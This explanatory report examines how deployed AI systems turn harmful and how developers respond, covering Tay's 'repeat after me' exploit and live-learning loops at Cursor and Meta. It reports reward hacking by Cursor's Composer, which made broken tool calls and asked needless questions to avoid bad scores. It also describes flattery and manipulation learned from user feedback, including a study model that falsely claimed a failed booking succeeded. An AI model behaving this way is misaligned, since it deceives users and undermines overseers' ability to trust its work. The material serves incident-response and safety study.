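# How fast deployed AI systems turn harmful, and how fast developers can respond

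## What happens between the first harmful output and the repair

AI incident response is the work of finding harmful behaviour in an AI system that people already use, stopping it, and repairing whatever caused it. The practice comes from computer security. *AIR* (2026), a paper that adapts it to AI, describes a cycle of detecting an incident, limiting its impact, restoring normal operation, and making a repeat less likely. The cycle is based on the assumption that preventive measures sometimes fail.

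A deployed system is an AI system used by people outside the team that built it. It is usually built around a model, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and during training the developer saves versions, called checkpoints, that it can put into service or restore later. The system also has a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes stored notes about each user. An AI agent also has tools that let it take actions, such as running code. A change in any of these parts can alter how the whole system behaves. Drift is any such change in behaviour over time, intended or not.

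*Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) quotes an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes once loaded. A fault in that file is therefore present on every server, but the developer has only one file to replace.

### Four routes to harmful behaviour

Some chatbots can pick up nasty behavior from their users through live learning, which means changing a system's weights or stored memory from its users' interactions while it stays in service. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, uses live learning on a coding model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service, records how users respond, and turns the responses into a reward signal, the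 score that a model is trained to raise. It then adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The full cycle takes about five hours.

Hostile users could try to feed such a loop bad examples. The loop can also go wrong without hostile users through reward hacking, in which the model raises the reward signal in a way its designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric.

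Stored memory is live learning on a smaller scale, since notes about a user affect that user, while changes to a model's weights affect everyone. In 2024 ChatGPT could save short notes about a user and read them in later chats. By May 2025, Willison wrote, it drew on a paying subscriber's past conversations in every new one.

Most chatbots' weights, however, stay fixed while people talk to them, and Willison considers the belief that they change one of the most common misconceptions about the technology. A conversation can still steer the model toward bad replies, because the model processes the current conversation again each time it responds. In February 2023, Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions with its Bing chatbot could provoke replies outside the tone it had designed, according to a company post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s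 ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Its remedy didn't require changing the weights. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, with the context cleared after each session.

Steering can also be slow and hard to see. A request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something else after an hour of messages about despair, or after a separate chat the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training for such cases, along with short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one chat to the next for a limited time. OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests itself, on cases it designed to be hard, and did not publish the starting rate.

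A third way a deployed system can turn harmful is through an update, which may replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or loosen a limit. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a response framework for AI developers, warns that a stream of small updates is risky if the developer does not assess each one before release. Developers take months to build a new base model but can change a deployed one much faster.

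An update also doesn't have to change the model. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. Programs that run the model as an agent used to stall several minutes into each hour, but now they work, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. Training next year's model on this year's chats also counts as an update, because users' words reach the weights months later, in a separate release.

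Finally, the system may not have changed at all, and users may have found a fault that was there at release. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release misses such faults: the methods are young, the range of possible uses is enormous, and some failures appear only when the model interacts with other systems or determined attackers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, even with its own staff as the users, a model built to work alone for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not captured. Harm from such a fault can grow quickly without any drift, because users tell each other how to trigger it.

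Public accounts often confuse these routes. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, turned abusive within a day in 2016. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* said it had "learned a little too much, too fast". Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and did not say that Tay had learned the abuse.

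The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. Rollback, which means replacing the current version of a system with an earlier one, suits a bad update. If the system became harmful by learning from users after deployment, rollback works only if the developer also stops or corrects that learning, since the same users may otherwise teach the restored version the same thing. Rollback may achieve nothing against a fault that was there from the start. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several past versions at once when a developer cannot tell whether the previous one is any safer.

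### From onset to disclosure

Whatever the route, an incident has six stages: onset, detection, decision, containment, repair and disclosure. They don't always happen in this order. Disclosure in particular can come early, and sometimes the public knows before the developer does.

Onset is the moment the harmful behaviour begins, and it is often hard to date. A service with millions of users produces some harmful replies on any ordinary day, so onset usually means a rise above the normal level. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsolved questions: when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as a new one. Laws also set their own thresholds. Two honest accounts of the same event can therefore give different durations.

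Detection means the developer recognises that something is wrong. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated checks that providers use: fast filters that screen messages as they pass, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs. People still catch many problems that these checks miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. That analysis covered problems with running cloud services, so the share may well differ for harmful replies.

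The longer an incident continues, the easier it is to detect and the more harm it does. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) observe that the signs of an attack may be clearer later, when its impact and scope may be much larger. They are writing about computer intrusions, but chatbots present the same problem. A few odd replies might be chance, and by the time the pattern is unmistakable, a great many people have seen such replies.

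Someone then has to decide how to respond. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to set criteria in advance for declaring an incident and to settle who has the authority to shut systems down. They also describe a conflict that slows the decision, since a team that wants to watch an attacker or investigate thoroughly has a reason to delay restoring normal service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for fast-moving failures, and human judgment for cases that need careful deliberation or that the triggers have missed.

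Containment stops the harmful behaviour from reaching people, but its cause may remain. O'Brien and colleagues sort containment measures by what they restrict: who may use the model, how often, which of its capabilities or features, and for what purposes. Their last category is shutdown. A developer can combine measures to suit the incident, for instance by filtering outputs for everyone and blocking a few users altogether. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds freezing the process that retrains the model, rolling back to a checkpoint known to be safe, and restricting what agents may do.

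Repair removes the cause and restores the service. When OpenAI found the unwanted behaviour in its long-running model, it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. Repair tends to take the longest of the stages. In 2012, when NIST issued the previous edition of its guidance, organisations usually responded to and recovered from a computer-security incident within a day or two. By 2025, Nelson and colleagues write, recovery often took weeks or months.

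Disclosure means telling people outside the company. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between formal notice to affected customers and regulators, statements to the press, and sharing technical details with other organisations. A company may do one of these within hours and never do another.

### The exposure window

Two durations determine how long the public is exposed. Time to detect runs from the first harmful behaviour to the developer's recognising it. Time to contain runs from that recognition until the harmful behaviour stops reaching people, so it includes the decision. Together they make up the exposure window:

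exposure window = time to detect + time to contain

Repair time doesn't count toward the window of exposure as long as containment holds. A company that has switched its product off can take a month to repair it without exposing anyone further, though its customers go without the service. If the company keeps the product running behind a filter that misses some harmful outputs, users remain exposed during the repair, and that month counts toward the window.

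A rough count of the damage follows from three numbers:

harmful outputs = outputs per hour × harmful share × hours in the exposure window

Suppose a service sends 1 million replies an hour, and 1 in 10,000 is normally harmful, or 100 an hour. Then something changes and the share rises to 5 in 10,000, or 500 an hour, which is 400 more than usual. The incident adds 6,400 harmful replies if the developer repairs the system after 16 hours, and 38,400 if the repair takes four days.

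Developers can act on each of the three numbers. Shutting the system down stops the hours from adding up, limiting use lowers the outputs per hour, and adding a filter lowers the harmful share. Suppose the invented service's engineers cannot yet find the cause but can install a filter that catches nine in ten harmful replies. The extra harmful replies drop from 400 an hour to 40 while the engineers keep looking.

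The formula counts outputs, not the harm they cause. One workable recipe for a poison may matter more than ten thousand insults, and an abusive post counts only once even if other people copy it. For an agent, the formula should count actions, and an incident can consist of a single action.

In the examples so far, the harmful share jumps once and then stays constant, as it might after a faulty update, so each hour of delay adds the same number of harmful replies. In the 16-hour case, acting two hours sooner prevents 800 of the 6,400 harmful replies, or one eighth.

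The behaviour could also keep getting worse. If the extra harmful share in the same invented service starts at 4 in 10,000 and doubles every two hours, the first two hours bring 800 extra harmful replies, the next two 1,600, and the next two 3,200. After *n* two-hour periods, the total is 800 × (2ⁿ − 1).

| Exposure window | Extra harmful replies, steady share | Extra harmful replies, share doubling every two hours |
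|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 800 | 800 |
| 4 hours | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 8 hours | 3,200 | 12,000 |
| 12 hours | 4,800 | 50,400 |
| 14 hours | 5,600 | 101,600 |
| 16 hours | 6,400 | 204,000 |

A developer that repairs the system at 14 hours instead of 16 avoids 102,400 harmful replies, slightly more than the total from the first 14 hours. Responding two hours sooner roughly halves the total at any point while the doubling continues, whether the time is saved through an earlier alarm, a shorter meeting or a faster rollback.

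Growth like this cannot last, because the extra harmful share in the example would be above 80% by the end of the first day, and one more doubling would take it past 100%. A real incident would probably level off well before that, since most users are not asking for anything that could go wrong. But the early growth is plausible for some routes. In live learning, the results of earlier learning can affect what the system learns next, and a trick for triggering an old fault spreads as people share it. While the growth lasts, a delay of one doubling period adds about as much harm as had already occurred.

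## How Microsoft's Tay turned abusive within a day

Tay is the best-known case of a chatbot turning harmful within hours. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. There is plenty of evidence that Tay became abusive quickly, but much less that it learned the abuse from users, even though people usually cite it as proof that hostile users can teach a system abuse in a single day.

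### Sixteen hours online

Microsoft's research division and Bing search team built Tay to study casual conversation. Tay was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, according to the project's website, as quoted by Snopes (2016). Microsoft built it mainly from anonymised public data, along with material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. On the site, Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. People could chat with Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*.

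Microsoft had some reason for confidence. XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, had 40 million users by the company's own count (WGBH, 2016). BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that similar bots in China and Japan had never caused comparable trouble. But China censors its internet, so XiaoIce's record was a poor guide to how anonymous users would treat a bot on Twitter.

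Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes an apology by Peter Lee, the corporate vice president who led Microsoft's research arm. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testers with that goal may not have tried hard to make Tay post abuse. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that the filters covered vulgarity and the like. Ars Technica also found that Tay gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

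The closest thing to an hourly record is a 2016 account by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space. He dated the first thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan, to 11:00 on launch day. For several hours, /pol/ users baited Tay more or less at random, which amused them but, in Thomas's view, did the bot no lasting damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered an undocumented command that made Tay post whatever the user typed after "repeat after me". By 16:55, somebody had posted instructions on /pol/ with a working example.

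Just past midnight, Tay posted that it needed sleep, then stopped posting. Thomas gave no time zone for his entries. Tay stayed online for about seven hours after the instructions appeared if the entries are in US Eastern time, as his university's location suggests, or about four hours if they are in Pacific time.

Microsoft has not said when its staff first noticed the abuse. A spokesperson told reporters that the company became aware of a coordinated effort "within the first 24 hours", but Tay ran for only 16 hours, so this does not narrow down the time. Accounts of the clean-up also conflict. Ethics Unwrapped says staff deleted the worst posts first and took Tay offline when that was not enough. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) says the deletions started on the morning of 24 March, after Tay had signed off at midnight. The Washington Post's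 *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) mentions one offensive reply that disappeared that morning while the reporter was writing about it. So at least some of the abuse stayed public for hours after Tay stopped posting. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported that screenshots kept circulating even after Microsoft had removed all the offensive posts.

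In his apology on 25 March, Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back online five days later. Fortune (2016) describes a post about smoking drugs in front of the police, followed by a loop in which Tay wrote "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. A reply on Twitter normally reached only people who followed both accounts, but these posts mentioned Tay's own account, so they filled the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the profile private and told CNBC that it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing. The loop needed no attackers, and because Tay regained access to its public account while Microsoft was still repairing the bot, the repair itself led to a second period of public exposure.

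### Where the figure of 96,000 posts comes from

Later accounts often say that Tay posted more than 96,000 times. The figure goes back to the Verge article of 24 March, which gives it in passing, in brackets, without saying how the reporter got it. The likeliest origin is the running total that Twitter displayed on every profile. Microsoft does not seem to have published a count of its own. Over 16 hours, the figure gives:

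96,000 posts ÷ 16 hours = 6,000 posts an hour = 100 posts a minute

This figure is an average for Twitter only, and the rate at the height of the abuse may have been much higher. It also counts every post, including greetings and bad jokes. Estimating the damage requires three numbers. The public has a decent figure for outputs per hour and a rough one for the number of hours, but nobody has published the share of posts that were abusive.

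Still, Tay posted too fast for some responses to be practical. A reviewer who needs ten seconds to read a post can check six a minute, so checking every post before it went out would have taken about 17 people reading at once, day and night. During an hour's meeting about what to do, Tay would have posted another 6,000 times.

### What Tay repeated and what it composed

In one exchange from the BuzzFeed News article, a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, and Tay replied that it didn't comment on such issues. The user then tried the "repeat after me" command, and Tay posted the remark. Whatever check applied to Tay's own answers apparently did not apply to text it copied. A picture game had a similar weakness. Tay would circle a face in a photograph and post a message over it, and users sent in photographs of Hitler.

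Copying accounts for much of the abuse. The Verge searched Tay's posts and found that many of the nastiest were Tay repeating users' words. The security blog post *Repeat After Me*, from flyingpenguin, goes further and argues that Tay learned nothing from its attackers. The blogger analysed tens of thousands of posts and found that users had almost always dictated the offensive ones, which was obvious from the full threads. Attackers took screenshots of only Tay's reply, so Tay seemed to be speaking for itself. This is the strongest evidence against the usual story that Tay learned abuse from users. However, the post gives no counts and links only to a small sample that the blogger calls non-random, so nobody can check the "almost always".

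Tay also produced offensive posts that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust happened, it answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* uses that reply to illustrate how far Tay's pattern matching was from human understanding. The Verge found that Tay had also contradicted itself within 15 hours, calling feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also writing "i love feminism now".

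These replies are good evidence that Tay could generate abuse without copying it word for word, but they don't show that it learned the abuse from users that day. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, which may already have included the material for a false claim about Hitler and atheism. The contradictions also fit a system that followed the cues in each conversation at least as well as one whose views were drifting steadily in one direction. To settle the matter, researchers would need Tay's answers to the same harmless questions before and after the abuse, or a record of what it stored from its conversations, neither of which is public.

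Some of the day's changes may have come from staff. Users tried persistently to get Tay to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry, and at one point it said that it did. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with one of a couple of nearly identical lines condemning it. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's team had stepped in, while Thomas thought the lines came from rules written to thwart trolls. Under either explanation, someone had written the new answer for Tay rather than Tay learning it from users.

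Reference works are less cautious. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on Tay, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, describes attackers using "repeat after me" to skew the data Tay learned from, until Tay repeated their abusive language unprompted to innocent users. This could have happened if dictated posts entered a store of past conversations that Tay drew on for later replies. But the sourcing is thin. The *Case Studies Page* of a forerunner to ATLAS, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, makes the same claim and lists two sources, Microsoft's apology and a 2019 retrospective in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The apology mentions only an attack and a vulnerability. The retrospective, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, does say that Tay internalised some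 of the trolls' language, and gives the reply about Ricky Gervais as its example.

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. On 24 March, it first attributed Tay's behaviour to learning, saying, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Later that day, it blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills". Lee apologised the next day and admitted a "critical oversight" but, as The Washington Post noted, did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. Microsoft also declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm. It has never disclosed what Tay kept from its conversations, how soon that material could affect replies to other people, or where "repeat after me" came from.

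In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas suspected that Tay's "repeat after me" function was left over from ALICE, a free chatbot that uses hand-written rules to match a user's phrases with set replies. A public copy of such rules included entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". When Thomas tried a live version of ALICE, "repeat this" made it echo his words, but "repeat after me" produced only three dots. This evidence shows only a resemblance between the two programs, and Thomas rightly called his conclusion an inference. The flyingpenguin post wrongly calls it "scientific proof". Years later, IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* still described it as unclear whether the function was built in or learned.

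If Thomas is right, much of the Tay incident came from a bad rule that Microsoft shipped in the chatbot and users found within a day, not from a failure of live learning.

### Why learning within hours worries response planners

Tay's timing makes it a useful case for people who plan incident response, even if the bot learned nothing. In Thomas's timeline, attackers published instructions five minutes after finding the command. Microsoft then took between four and seven hours to withdraw the bot. The attackers needed nobody's approval and did not have to agree on why the trick worked, whereas a company has to notice the problem, find someone with the authority to act, and accept the embarrassment of pulling a product on the day it launched.

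The delay does more harm when one system talks to many people. A customer-service worker who starts abusing callers insults one at a time, and a supervisor can send that worker home while the others keep working. Tay was a single system in thousands of conversations, so a trick that worked for one user could work for the others.

Publicity then brings in more attackers. The people baiting Tay wanted outrageous posts, and every screenshot of one also advertised the method. BuzzFeed News describes the abuse growing as others noticed and joined in. Visibrain's *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft’s racist chatbot disaster* (2016), from a company that sells social-media monitoring, counted 133,160 tweets about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon, more than Tay had posted. Many of them must have come after the shutdown, but they give an idea of how many people might have joined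 in had Tay stayed up.

Live learning would also make a system harder to test. Engineers test one version before release, but if the system then learns from the public for six hours, nobody has tested the version in service. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time to test each new checkpoint, but engineers would have no time to test between updates if a system changed with every conversation.

A learned fault is also harder to find than an ordinary programming mistake, which a colleague can usually trace to a faulty line and fix. It may come from thousands of stored conversations, most of which look harmless individually, or from small changes across a model's weights, where there is no single entry to delete. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint avoids the search, but only if the team can tell which checkpoint came before the bad learning. In an incident like Tay's, with random baiting from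 late morning and a working exploit by late afternoon, engineers could reasonably disagree about which checkpoint to restore.

Contemporary reports on Tay support the parts of this argument about the speed of the attackers, the reach of a single system and the appeal of publicity. The case gives little support to the claim about testing, because the "repeat after me" command was probably present while Microsoft was testing and the testers missed it. It gives even less support to the claim about learned data, because a team that knew about the command could presumably have disabled it without retraining anything.

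Ordinary incident response can still work when a system turns harmful quickly. Microsoft could have stopped Tay completely at any time by switching it off. The company seems to have lacked a decision made in advance about when to do so, of the kind that Nelson and colleagues recommend for computer security. If Microsoft had told whoever was on duty to suspend the account after ten confirmed abusive posts in an hour, without asking anyone, the time between the instructions on /pol/ and the shutdown might have shrunk from several hours to one. A cap of ten posts a minute would have cut Tay's average output by 90% in the meantime, though it would also have made the launch duller.

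### Loud failures and quiet ones

Tay is probably a poor model for dangerous AI incidents because its failure was about as easy to notice as a failure can be. Its posts were public, a single line was enough to show the offence, and both reporters and the people it insulted were watching. One of those people, Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, posted a screenshot overnight of an insult that another user had prompted. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice about a medicine doesn't attract this attention, because each user sees one plausible reply and has no reason to complain.

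A rare fault that goes unnoticed can easily produce more harmful output than an obvious one. If we assume that Tay posted at its average rate for seven hours and that one in ten of those posts was abusive, it made 4,200 abusive posts. A hypothetical service that sends 1 million replies an hour, with a fault that makes 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, would produce 100 harmful replies an hour and pass Tay's total after 42 hours. If nobody noticed the fault for 30 days, the service would send 72,000 harmful replies.

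Tay may also have been abusive on Kik and GroupMe, where outsiders could not see its conversations. The published evidence comes almost entirely from Twitter. If Microsoft had released Tay only on the messaging apps, abuse of the same command might have gone unreported for much longer, although trolls would also have had much less reason to exploit it.

Conspicuous failures can still do harm, even though the objection is right about detection. Microsoft did not switch Tay off quickly once the instructions were out, and nine years later an equally public failure of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also lasted 16 hours. Public attention alerts the company but also attracts attackers, so an incident can be growing fastest just as staff find out about it. Quinn's case also shows that a count of posts does not measure how harmful each one is. One insult aimed at someone who is already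 the target of a harassment campaign is worse than a rude reply to a stranger who asked for it.

### What researchers and Microsoft took from it

Researchers have mostly treated Tay as a failure of design and control. In the AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 6*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assigns it to all three of its types of failure: Tay's behaviour did not match its designers' intentions, it behaved unsafely because of the inputs it received, and nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it ran. All three apply whether or not Tay learned anything. The entry dates the incident to 24 March in one field and 23 March in another, a small example of how hard it is to date the onset of harm, even when the whole incident happens within a day.

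According to the IEEE Spectrum retrospective, some commentators blamed the toxicity of social media for Tay's behavior, and others blamed Microsoft's design decisions. Quinn wrote at the time that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later took much the same position, as IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reports: "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility".

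Lee's apology had been more defensive. He wrote that Microsoft would do everything possible to limit technical exploits but could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. That is probably true, and it is a reason to try new systems with fewer users first. When Microsoft introduced Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016, it was available only by invitation on Kik.

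## Systems that learn from their users today

Developers still update most large chatbots in discrete releases, and the weights stay fixed between releases. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a research paper from March 2026, describes the usual model as a "static artifact" that gains nothing from the people who use it. Later that year, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* similarly described systems that save what they learn while working in text files, which software feeds back to the model when they seem relevant. Neither source is a developer's account of its own chatbot, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

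Some companies are trying to shorten the gap between releases. When Elon Musk announced a public beta of Grok 4.2 on 17 February 2026, he promised weekly improvements based on user feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. Even if xAI kept that promise, Grok would still change through separate releases, one each week.

Companies can also buy live learning for narrower products. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, sells a platform that collects feedback from a customer's product and automatically uses it to retrain an openly available model. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory raised $45 million and that its clients include Harvey, which uses the platform to train models on contract analysis. Models that edit their own weights are further from deployment. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes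 a laboratory model that did so in November, but the model was practising maths problems and had no users to learn from.

### Cursor's live-learning loop

The best-documented case of live learning is at Cursor, which tried it on its product Tab before using it on Composer. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a constant supply of accepted and rejected suggestions.

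Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward signal. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The result is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being useful, without anyone having to write that rule. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated. The model it produced made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

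This kind of training needs fresh data. Users' reactions to one version show how to improve that version, but they are out of date once the weights change, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can take the next training step. A longer pause for testing therefore makes the training data worse. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours when Cursor described it. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per round if every user gets the new version.

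According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described Composer's five-hour loop in March 2026. The loop works in a similar way, but Composer is an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions, and programmers usually respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor releases a new checkpoint only if its tests, including its own CursorBench, show no significant loss of quality.

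Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. With the improved Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. Live learning seems to have made the product modestly better, at least on the measures Cursor chose.

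### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor also reported two cases of reward hacking in the loop. Composer often has to call a tool, such as to read a file, and sometimes writes the call incorrectly. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls from the training data. A broken call could therefore never earn a bad score, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

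To see why, suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a discarded example scores 0. An honest attempt with success probability *p* then scores 2*p* − 1 on average. When *p* is below 50%, that average is negative, so a broken call, which is discarded, scores better than an honest attempt. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, but it hasn't explained how its staff noticed them.

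In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants some questions, since programmers' requests can be ambiguous, but the reward function didn't penalise asking too many. The editing rate began to fall steeply. Staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

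In both cases, Composer could score zero by avoiding the work. Tab's reward also gives zero for making no suggestion, but that is intended, because a programmer who is typing loses little without one. By contrast, someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug is waiting for the fix.

Cursor has published no dates for either case, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. If a hack took a week to notice, the company could have released 33 checkpoints in that time, and a gradual decline across them might be hard to see in any single test.

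### Harms that users like or cannot see

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from real users, but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Programmers who need working code will object when it cheats, so their complaints alert developers to each attempted hack, much as a bug report would.

This has some merit, because simulations have problems of their own. Cursor found unexpected reward hacking in the artificial tasks it built to train a later model, Composer 2.5. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is simulated and behaves differently in it. Training on real interactions avoids this problem. It can also work outside programming. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*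 (2026) reports that training on logs of real chatbot conversations improved a model's ability to follow instructions without damaging its other abilities on standard tests.

But the clarifying questions are weak support for Cursor's claim. Composer learned to ask them while real programmers were using it, and it kept being rewarded for them until staff noticed the editing rate falling. Any annoyance users felt did not correct the model. Jackson and colleagues' argument also depends on a large condition, that the reward truly captures what users want. Even a reward that did so would not protect users from harms they enjoy or never find out about.

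An experiment at Meta found that training a chatbot to win users' approval can make it less helpful. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version trained most strongly to attract hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by about 16%.

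The model also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since real users often left one at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Hearts increased overall, so users' reactions did not reveal the problem.

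The signal that caused needless goodbyes, a minor nuisance, also worked against safety. Users seldom reward a refusal, so the reward model (a model that predicts which replies will get a heart) sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on a separate safety score to counterbalance the hearts. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o that drew on users' thumbs-up ratings made the model flatter people.

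In Meta's experiment, each training run took one or two days on 256 processors, and people compared the results before deciding what to do next, so it was not live learning in Cursor's sense. That pause gave staff a chance to read the goodbyes. An automatic loop with the same reward would have continued training without this check.

A harm that only a few users like is harder to find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, and some rated it higher when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. An average over all users would hardly show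 the harm. The model also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so good scores on such tests are weaker evidence that other systems trained on feedback are safe.

The simulation probably made vulnerable users too easy to identify, because Williams and colleagues had another model write background details that hinted at each one's gullibility. Real users do not come with such descriptions, but they reveal a lot about themselves to chatbots, and stored memory gives a system more information about them.

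The same study covered harms that users cannot see. Simulated customers asked the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error visible only to the chatbot. The customers gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would discover the missing booking at the airport, long after leaving the rating.

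A system that learns from its users can get worse even when those users are honest. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work as customer-service agents by day and retrained them each night on the conversations that seemed to have gone well, judging by the customer's reaction. The simulated customers could not see the database where their requests succeeded or failed, so they sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. The larger of the two models completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Some of that decline may have come from the nightly training itself, because models trained only on real successes also got worse, though the larger one fell only to 13%.

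Programmers can spot bad output more easily than these customers, because much bad code fails when they run it. But an edit with a security hole can work normally and stay in a codebase for years, leaving data exposed, and Cursor's measure of edits that persist would count it as a success.

### How quickly a bad lesson takes hold

Kongsilp also ran a simulated online shop in which customers did know whether the assistant had bought the right thing. A separate model classified their reactions and selected which attempts the assistant would learn from. An early version of this model classified polite disappointment as approval, so if a customer thanked the assistant for trying but left empty-handed, the assistant learned from the failed attempt. Three of five assistants collapsed on the first day, after learning from one to three such attempts, and none of the three recovered during the two-week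 trial.

Across three versions of the reader, seven of 20 assistants learned from a failed attempt on their first night. Six of those seven scored between 0 and 3 out of 100 at the end of the two weeks. There were few early lessons, so one bad lesson could make up most of a night's training.

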